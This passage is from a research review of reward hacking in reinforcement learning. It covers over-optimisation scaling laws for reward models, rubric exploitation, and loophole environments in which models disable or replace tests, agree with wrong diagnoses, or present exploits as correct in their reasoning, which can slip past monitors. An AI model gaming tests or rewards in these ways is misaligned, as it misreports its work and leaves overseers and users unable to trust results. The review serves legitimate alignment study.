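The absent-supervisor task offers a shortcut that designers always want the agent to avoid. Taking it always lowers the hidden score by 30 points, but it lowers the observed reward by the same amount only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half the runs. An agent that took the shortcut in every unsupervised run would therefore show an average gap of 15 points. Both rows show this gap, which suggests that the agents took the shortcut in nearly every unsupervised run. The larger model still reached more than half of the maximum hidden score of about 40,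 so its exploitation was almost complete in frequency but only partial in severity. Its runs stopped before training had converged, so these results might have changed with more training. In further tests on this task, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but did not prevent it.

### The limits of small environments

Simulators measure the severity of reward exploitation exactly, but only against the true reward that researchers choose. Pan and colleagues trained diabetes agents on a proxy based on health, and the agents improved health but raised costs, which the true reward penalised. Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse, using a proxy that prioritised cost and a true reward based on health. Both studies recorded a loss of true reward, but the loss in the second put the simulated patient in much greater danger.

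Small environments also provide little evidence about how often real proxies fail. Pan and colleagues deliberately designed the flaws in their proxies, while Karwowski and colleagues generated flaws at random, so neither study sampled the mistakes designers make. Laidlaw and colleagues chose environments already known for reward hacking, so it is unsurprising that all their unrestricted agents failed.

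These agents usually train on one task with one flawed reward, so the experiments can't show whether a habit of exploiting rewards spreads to other tasks. The tomato robot comes closest to tampering, because it changes what it observes instead of watering the plants. But it learns this without first learning a milder exploit, so this experiment can't show whether gaming leads to tampering. Small agents also have to find an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it, whereas a language model may already know how programmers write tests and where those tests are likely to be weak.

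## Measured curves for models trained on learned rewards

Developers of language models can't write a formula for a helpful answer, so they often train a reward model on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts their choices. In the standard version, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), so an answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of comparisons. Training a policy on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It tends to push the policy towards answers unlike those that people compared, where the reward model's scores are less reliable.

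### A large model in place of human judges

Measuring the resulting loss of true reward would require many human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. These models are small by today's standards, but later researchers have reused the design.

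Gao and colleagues optimised the proxies with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n answers and leaves the network unchanged. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning changes the network and can move much further from the starting policy.

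With both methods, gold reward rose and then fell as the proxy reward kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The results closely fitted these formulas:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it wears off. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

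### Where the curves peak

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, where its height is α²/4β. It returns to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its height is βd. It returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

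The table gives an example with made-up coefficients, α = 1 for both methods and β = 0.2 or 0.4.

| | Best-of-n, β = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 | 20.1 |
| Gain in gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL divergence where the gain returns to zero | 25 | 148 |

At zero, the policy is no better than before optimisation. Best-of-n reaches its peak here with about 1,400 samples, but it would need about 200 billion to lose the whole gain. At a KL divergence of 10, where Gao and colleagues' best-of-n measurements end, it would still have 93% of its peak gain. Both formulas keep falling without limit below zero, so they imply that the whole gain is eventually lost, but this extrapolates from a gradual decline.

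Errors unrelated to quality, as in the earlier bell-curve example, would slow the rise in gold reward but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model might keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all sizes of reward model, while β fell smoothly as size increased. Small changes in β have large effects because it appears in an exponent. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the KL divergence at the peak from 20 to 41 and the peak gain by 25%. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever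 their size.

Policy size made less difference. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also similar. In several of Pan and colleagues' simulators, larger networks exploited the proxy more. But two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues' policies had already learned from human demonstrations, whereas the simulated agents had to discover their strategies by trial and error.

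A KL penalty did not make the reward model harder to exploit. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made them stop earlier along that curve. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues also calculate what would happen if developers regularly retrained the reward model on fresh comparisons. Splitting a run of length d into k equal stages adds βd log k to the final gold reward. In the reinforcement learning example, a single run to a KL divergence of 148 loses its whole gain, but four stages with the same total d would end with a gain of 6.8. The calculation assumes α and β are the same at every stage, which they did not test.

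The gold model is an imperfect substitute for human judgment. An answer that both the gold model and the proxy overrate counts as an improvement, so the curves may understate exploitation. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, and that more capable ones might abruptly break these trends.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

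Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), increases the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, compared with the starting policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. The researchers trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of KL constraint, and GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than a human-written one.

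Win rates again rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting points. Under loose constraints, the best results often came after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation when trained with IPO. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form they used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

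Rafailov and colleagues think the decline occurs because a limited set of comparisons leaves much of the policy undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one comparison in which A beats B and another in which B beats A. DPO's training loss is equally low whether the policy chooses A and B half the time each or always chooses C, which nobody rated. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

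### How much preference data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples, and recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy.

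This peak closely followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak height when the labels always matched the gold model's ranking, and about 95% to 96% when a third of the labels differed from it. Using log M without the square root worked almost as well. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2% with the square root. Under both formulas, the peak rises slowly as M grows. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

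Under simplified assumptions, Aouad and colleagues also prove that true reward can rise by at most σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, this limit stops rising at a K of about 2.6 with 600 comparisons and 8.7 with 300,000, so developers with little data should stop sooner.

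Although this limit levels off, true reward could still fall below it. Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to the limit if its proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the data. Maximising such a proxy harder can't lower average true reward, but real reward models have no such guarantee. The fits don't show whether true reward falls below the limit, because they describe only the height of each peak. Best-of-n with 8,192 samples reaches a KL divergence of only 8, so some proxies might not have reached their true peaks.

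### What happens on single questions

Gao and colleagues' averages are smooth even though results on single questions can change abruptly, as with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that best-of-n selected.

| Samples, n | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
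| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

On this question, exploitation was sudden but temporary. Gold reward fell by 0.82 between 10 and 100 samples, as the selected answer changed from the correct one to one about stirring liquid, then to one about a tornado. Gold reward later recovered because the answers with the highest proxy scores happened to score well under the gold model too.

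*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) looked for local failures during training by comparing a small language model's answers to 64 prompts at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model). It counted a case of reward hacking whenever the learned reward for a prompt rose while a language-model judge's score fell. In one case, an answer about tax software went from recommending TurboTax to inventing products called UberTax and LyftTax. The learned reward rose, while the judge's score fell from 6 to 2 out of 10.

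The rate was highest, at 14.5%, when training was aggressive and had no KL penalty. In 3 of 12 training settings, individual prompts showed reward hacking that did not appear in the changes in checkpoint averages. The 95% confidence interval for this share is 0% to 50%, and one of the three settings had only a single case.

Chance may also explain many of the local failures. Across 1,920 comparisons, the learned reward rose while the judge's score fell 127 times, and the reverse happened 122 times. If training were steadily exploiting the reward model, the first pattern should be clearly more common. Excluding changes smaller than 0.2 reduced the number of cases counted as reward hacking from 127 to 86. Abahana used only one judge score per answer, so repeated scoring could help separate exploitation from noise.

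### Ensembles and shared errors

If different reward models make different mistakes, exploiting several at once should be harder for a policy than exploiting one. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five reward models. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. These were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but scored optimised answers differently. Two models with different pretraining (the initial training on general text) gave their top scores to different answers from the same set of 16 more than half the time.

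Ensembles of reward models led to better policies than single reward models, especially when their members had different pretraining. Some exploits survived because all the members made the same error. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for overall quality. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why ensembles help only partly. If the members' errors are independent and average out to zero, the expected loss of true reward shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of reward models, so four times as many models would halve it. But if all the members overrate an exploit by one point, their average does too, and adding more models of the same kind won't help.

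Ensembles can also make training look better than it is. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve school mathematics problems using rewards from language-model evaluators. Rewards from several evaluators rose more smoothly than rewards from one, but accuracy still fell late in training while the reward kept rising.

Another approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the reward model is uncertain. In Abahana's most aggressive setting, this lowered the rate of reward hacking from 14.5% to about 11%, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

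### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Reward models often favour long answers, so developers may add a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested such a penalty on a language model with 3 billion parameters, with four training runs at each penalty strength.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
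| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty shifted the optimization pressure from length to confidence. This is plausible because hedging takes words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. But the rise in confidence is small compared with the 15-point fall in accuracy. The researchers also set the penalty's strength by hand instead of matching it to the reward model's length bias, so it may have been too strong. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, which suggests that the model had not lost its knowledge.

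Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it or gone too far, even if the auditors know the true reward of every answer. The same corrected reward model can have any of these effects, depending on the policy that developers train with it. To tell the effects apart, researchers need to examine answers from the trained policies and measure other possible biases as well as the one they corrected. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out that a correction had moved the bias.

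### Rewards based on rubrics

Some developers replace a single overall score with a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the maximum safe dose". A language model, the verifier, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026, presented at ICML), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions using either a weak or a strong verifier. Three more capable models then regraded the answers.

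Every 25 training steps, the study measured how often all three judges rejected a criterion that the verifier had newly marked as met.

| Verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend | Between 19% and 28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, exploitation grew and then levelled off well below 100%. These figures are lower bounds, because a credit counted as legitimate if even one judge approved it. They also cover only new credits, so they aren't hack rates for whole answers. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise on medical questions, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size mattered little.

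As training continued, the policies found more opportunities for exploits, but the kinds of exploit barely changed and did not become more serious. The most common was to satisfy only one part of a criterion that required several. Another was to mention the right topic without making the required claim. The lack of more serious exploits is limited evidence against escalation, because the policies could only write answers and had no access to the software that computed their rewards.

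The exploitation also hurt performance outside the training rubrics. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The weak verifier's reward didn't indicate that training should stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign by measuring how likely the policy was to produce rubric-guided answers when it couldn't see the rubric. This likelihood closely tracked the three judges' scores and peaked at about the same time.

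Even with the strong verifier, the medical answers' factual correctness fell by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale and their conciseness by 2.91, while completeness rose by 1.07. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts when they graded without it. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content, so the model could score well by writing long answers that covered every item.

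The policy trained with the strong verifier kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training. But HealthBench is also a rubric, and 76% of its weight rewards responses for what they include, so it shares much of the flaw that the policy had learned to exploit.

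## Training runs that leave a known loophole in place

People can often disagree about whether an answer deserved the score a reward model or rubric gave it. Some researchers avoid this problem by leaving one known loophole in an automatic test and keeping a second, secure check that plays no part in training. The model can earn full reward by doing the task or by using the loophole, and the secure check shows which it did at every step.

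### A few bad examples

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built such an environment around an arithmetic puzzle. The model must combine several numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it returns edited versions of both. It earns reward if the returned test passes, which it can achieve by solving the puzzle, weakening the test or changing the puzzle. An attempt counts as an exploit if it passes without solving the original puzzle.

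Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Only two learned to exploit the loophole, and the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then added supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, before the reinforcement learning. The examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept every example that passed the test, as developers commonly do, so about 190 of the 15,599 examples (1.2%) were exploits.

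These few exploits were enough to lead some models to hack most of the time after reinforcement learning. Hack rates were still close to zero when that training began, but those of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B climbed to between 80% and 90% during it and exceeded 96% in a final test that used each model's most likely output. With ordinary random sampling, Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 85%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Without the exploits in the examples, Qwen2.5-7B's hack rate also stayed near zero, and the model learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles.

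Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples each, varying the share of exploits from set to set. The table shows the models' approximate hack rates after reinforcement learning.

| Exploits among the examples | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 19% | 40% |
| 10% or 20% | 80% | 45–52% | 45–52% |

Llama-3.2-3B's hack rate stayed below 20% after it saw 190 exploits among 15,599 examples, but reached 80% after it saw only 100 among 2,000. The share of exploits seems to matter more than their number, although the larger set also gave the model more honest examples to learn from. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that learned to exploit without any examples, had a hack rate of about 60% in that case. A set in which 95% of the examples were honest seems to have lowered that rate, probably by teaching the model to solve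 the puzzle.

The examples also influenced which exploit a model used. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, trained without examples, always changed the target to a number it could reach. Both exploits edit the files that determine the reward, so this environment can't show whether milder gaming leads to tampering.

Some exploitation carried over to HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that another language model judged to be exploits rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Qwen3-8B reached 17%. On harder problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming interviews, the three models' rates were between 10% and 14%. The models mostly stopped disabling tests and wrote programs that returned the expected answers to the visible tests instead. Penalising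 exploits during the puzzle training cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate on HumanEval to 15%, so the exploitation in training probably caused much of the increase. However, the HumanEval prompts had the same two-file format and promise of reward for passing the test as in training, so the behaviour spread only to a closely related situation.

### When honest work rarely pays

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tracked exploitation in two models that had no such examples, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained the models on medium and hard LeetCode problems for 200 steps, with 256 answers per step. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests, but the model could replace the tests with its own.

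The same three stages appeared in all five runs of each model. In roughly the first ten steps, many answers replaced the tests with new ones that still checked the program, and the program failed them. Between steps 10 and 25, replacement tests became rarer and honest attempts more common, although most of these failed too. At step 20, training would have appeared to be removing the exploit. After step 25, the models began writing replacement tests that could not fail, and this became the most common kind of answer. The final hack rate was 99.9% for Phi-4-mini and 78.9% for Llama-3.2-3B.

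Wu and Tang suspected that the exploit returned because honest work earned so little reward. To test this, they limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training update, using caps from 50 down to 10. Tighter caps shortened the honest stage and made the exploit take over sooner in both models. The caps changed neither the loophole nor its reward, so this is good evidence that honest successes had been holding the exploit back.

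Wu and Tang also trained the models on easy and medium problems without a cap. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never returned to the exploit, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, went back to it. Wu and Tang suggest that honest practice made the models' later exploits more effective by teaching them what a passing answer looks like, but they did not test this separately.

Difficulty matters because it determines how much more the exploit earns than honest work. An exploit that always works earns 3.5, while honest programs that compile earn 0.5 + 3p on average, where p is the share of problems they solve. The exploit's advantage is 3(1 − p), which is 2.4 if the model solves 20% of the problems and 1.5 if it solves half. The advantage disappears only when the model solves every problem, so easier problems might only delay the exploit's takeover.

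Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this possibility in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using a similar loophole and the same reward values. They trained Qwen3-4B ten times on each of several sets of 992 problems, and counted a run as reward hacking if exploits came to outnumber correct answers. This happened in all ten runs on the hardest set, where the model initially solved 20% of the problems, and in six of the ten on the easiest, where it initially solved 49%. In those six, it happened about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps barely changed their hack rates.

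This is some of the best evidence that easier problems can do more than delay exploitation. With ten runs per set, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time, but runs in which a monitor penalised suspected exploits showed the same pattern. Exploitation also took over in some runs and not in others under identical settings, which the average doesn't show. The four honest runs are evidence of resistance to the exploit only if the model kept trying it.

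Wong and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for passing some of the tests, which raises the reward for honest attempts that almost succeed. Exploitation started slightly later, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the final hack rates were about the same.

In a second environment, the model answered patients' questions, and each patient also suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. A correct answer earned 1, and an incorrect answer that agreed with the patient earned 0.5. After training, the model agreed with wrong suggestions roughly 22 percentage points more often than it did after training without the loophole. Always agreeing would earn about 0.75 on average, which is more than the model could initially earn from its own answers, since only about 25% of them were correct. Wong and colleagues call agreeing a suboptimal strategy, but that holds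 only in comparison with answering more of the questions correctly, which the model could not yet do.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a simpler test of the same idea. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote short texts that had to meet requirements such as "no commas". The reward combined a score for meeting these requirements with a bonus for including the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned. The researchers varied how they scored the requirements.

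| Scoring of the honest task | Honest score during training | Steps until half the texts said "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must meet every requirement | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest requirement only | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Any one requirement is enough | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

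The word spread fastest when the honest score could not improve, either because the task was too hard or because the model had already mastered it. Small differences, such as between 47 and 51, may be due to chance, but the difference between 38 and 77 is large.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation would produce this pattern. Suppose the word adds 0.2 to the reward and appears in 1% of texts. If all texts score the same without this bonus, a text with the word scores about 10 standard deviations above the average. If scores without the bonus vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, a text with the word is on average only about 2 standard deviations above, so training reinforces the word much less.

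This exploit also interferes little with the task, since a text can include "silver" and still meet the requirements. In the last two rows, the honest score rose while the word was becoming very frequent, so the model was still learning the task.

In Wu and Tang's runs, exploitation replaced the skill that training was supposed to teach. The table compares models trained with and without the loophole after the researchers removed access to the tests.

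| Model | LeetCode, trained with loophole | LeetCode, trained without | HumanEval, trained with loophole | HumanEval, trained without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 1.2% | 15.2% | 57.3% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.9% | 6.8% | 43.2% | 48.7% |

Phi-4-mini solved almost none of the LeetCode problems, but its HumanEval score was 84% of its score after honest training. Its coding ability was severely damaged on the kind of task where it had learned to exploit the tests and moderately damaged on easier programming problems. Two Qwen3 models had hack rates of 79% and 75% in the same environment, yet they solved 11.5% and 14% of the LeetCode problems when they could not exploit the tests.

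### Forecasting the takeover

To find out what determines the timing, Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs under 33 recipes, each a combination of model, problem order, learning rate and other settings. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and two loopholes. One let the model replace the tests, and the other rewarded programs that passed only the examples in the prompt.

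Their simulator, SimHack, tracks the probability that each problem ends in a correct answer, an exploit or anything else. It stores these probabilities as log-odds, as in the two-strategy model of training. At each step, it draws outcomes for the problems in the batch and compares each reward with the average for that problem. It then shifts the log-odds on all problems, including those outside the batch, according to how strongly the problems were linked in real training runs. This lets the simulator represent an exploit that spreads from one problem to another.

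Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then predicted when exploitation would begin in the larger one under eight recipes. Their predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict another five gave an average error of 23.5%, which shows how much onset varies by chance. Both methods had zero error for one recipe, which used a lower learning rate. This suggests that none of its runs reached the threshold, since the researchers recorded the final step as the onset for runs that never did. Without that recipe, the errors would be 12.9% and 26.9%.

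Onset depended on more than the initial hack rate. One policy exploited the loophole more often before training than another, but took longer to reach the threshold. Changing the training recipe for the same initial policy also shifted onset substantially. Sampling more answers per problem tended to make onset earlier, because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare exploit.

Exploitation also began earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orders. This is consistent with the finding that easier problem sets reduce exploitation, because putting easy problems first leaves the hard ones for later, when correct answers are scarce and the exploit has less competition. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four other orders, which delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard ones. A developer who stops training at onset could therefore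 train for almost twice as long with these orders, though they don't remove the loophole.

The second loophole shows that a rare error can spread more than a common one. At first, most programs that passed only the examples were ordinary wrong solutions, and few simply returned memorised answers. Memorised answers still came to dominate, probably because they pass the examples every time, whereas a wrong solution passes partly by luck.

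### Exploits that are too rare or too varied

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had much more trouble getting exploitation to spread. It trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and tried many training settings. Each prompt contained hints that could in principle let a model work out the exploit. The models learned to use the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the reward from the vulnerable test and the reward from the secure test grew five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the cases behind that gap were genuine attempts at the problem with bugs that the vulnerable test missed.

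The researchers suspected that Qwen3 models don't readily carry a habit of exploiting from one problem to another. They fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested them on 13 new types. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B both found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen3-32B exploited fewer than 5%.

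The model family can't be the whole explanation, because exploitation became dominant in Qwen3 models in the other experiments. In those environments, the same exploit worked on every problem, so each success reinforced a behaviour that would earn reward again on the next problem. In EleutherAI's environment, an exploit that worked on one problem failed on most of the others. A model would have to learn 26 separate exploits or the general habit of looking for flaws, and Qwen3 seems slow to learn that habit.

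How often the model tries an exploit also matters. Prime Intellect asked its 1-billion-parameter model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a different word in each run.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.6% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.8% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.6% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
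| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits spread slowly but that no level of rarity is safe. These results support the first claim better than the second. With 128 stories per step, even "Tuesday" should have appeared about once every five steps before training had any effect, so the runs did not test exploits too rare to be sampled. The three lowest starting rates also match one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so those rates are very imprecise.

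*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) defines a loophole's exposure as the number of answers sampled per step, times the share that contain the exploit, times the chance that the verifier accepts it. The verifiers were language-model judges with known flaws, such as accepting an answer that merely claims to be correct. Exposure predicted which loophole a model would exploit first. In control runs where the researchers had not seeded the model with the exploits, exposure was below 0.03, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. At that level, fewer than nine exploits would earn reward in 300 steps if exposure stayed constant. The exposure of "Tuesday" was about seven times higher, at 0.2.

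### Warning signs before exploitation is common

A low hack rate can mean that a model can't exploit the loophole or that it is about to start. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for signs that would distinguish these cases. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on contest problems, using incomplete tests with three known exploits. During training, they regularly asked the model whether each program in a fixed set solved its problem, whether an incomplete test would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the problem. Two other language models scored the replies.

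The scores for the three questions crossed a common threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103, before the hack rate reached a sustained 25% at about step 164. The abilities measured by the first two questions also help a model write correct programs, so their early rise is only a weak sign of later hacking. A combined measure requiring high scores on all three questions was a better predictor. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5%, the average hack rate twenty steps later was 37% for those that scored high on this measure and 5% for those that scored low.

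The combined measure reflects the ability to exploit more than the tendency to do so. When the hack rate was about 40%, Beigi and colleagues replaced the flawed reward with the true one. The hack rate fell to 3%, but the measure hardly changed. After 80 steps they restored the flawed reward, and the hack rate rose to 25% within 22 steps. Training on the true reward had not removed the exploit from the model. The exploit may have returned quickly partly because the starting rate was higher, since 3% is already well past the slow early stage of an exploit's spread.

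Other branches of the run left one of the three loopholes open and closed the other two. The model switched to the exploit that still worked. Sixty steps later, that exploit alone appeared in 49% to 61% of attempts, depending on which loophole remained. Closing two loopholes therefore changed which exploit the model used much more than it changed the overall rate of exploitation.

With all three loopholes open, the hack rate levelled off near 65%, but most of the rise came in the last sixty steps, which is too short a period to show that this level was stable. About 86% of the model's programs passed the incomplete tests, and 12% passed the complete ones. An attempt counted as an exploit only if it failed nearly all the complete tests, so about 9% of programs passed only the incomplete tests but weren't counted as exploits. The 35% of attempts outside the hack rate therefore can't all be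 assumed to be honest work. The share passing the complete tests had peaked at 49% around step 100, so exploits replaced solutions that the model had been able to write.

Larger models hacked more often in this environment, with final hack rates of 8% at 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. The smallest model also scored poorly on the three questions, which suggests that it lacked the ability to exploit the tests.

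Exploits early in training may not look deliberate. In another experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on examples of exploits and measured hack rates from 0.03% to 61% as training progressed. The researchers searched the model's written reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, the reasoning behind 62.5% of 56 exploits contained no such words, compared with 17% of 192 exploits later on. Beigi and colleagues saw a similar change in how their model described programs that exploited the tests. At step 40, its reasoning presented 82% of these programs as correct, while at step 200 it described 74% as wrong. A monitor that searches reasoning for signs of intent could therefore miss exploitation early in training, when it is easiest to stop.

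EleutherAI also tried to estimate the probability of exploits too rare to observe. The researchers started the model's reasoning with text that tended to lead to exploits, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. The early estimates were too low by factors ranging from hundreds to about 100,000, but their trend perfectly separated the six cases in which an exploit later exceeded 10% from the ten in which it didn't. Eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, so this was a much easier test than forecasting a real reinforcement learning run.

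### What decides the outcome

An exploit was most likely to take over when it worked on every task, the model already produced it occasionally, and honest attempts usually failed. Removing any one of these conditions could be enough to prevent this. EleutherAI varied the loopholes, so a single exploit worked on fewer tasks. Khalifa and colleagues filtered the examples so that the model did not start out producing the exploit. Phi-4-mini could solve the easier problems, so its honest attempts failed less often. A loophole in the test therefore did not always lead to exploitation, even when it stayed open throughout training.

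It is harder to show that agents will keep mixing exploits and honest work on the same tasks. Wu and Tang's runs with final hack rates between 75% and 79% are possible examples, and their KL penalty can't explain why those rates stayed below 100%. Its strength was only 0.001, while the exploit's reward advantage was often above 2, so the best policy under the penalty would exploit almost every time. But the runs ended after 200 steps, and the rates might have kept rising with more training.

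The rule for counting exploits can also make exploitation and honest work appear to coexist. Wong and colleagues don't count an answer as an exploit if it replaces the tests but also solves the problem. Deng and colleagues count such an answer if the replacement tests are too weak. Under Wong and colleagues' rule, a model that replaces the tests every time and solves 20% of the problems has a hack rate of 80%. The clearest case of coexistence is Prime Intellect's hidden word, where the exploit did not prevent honest work.

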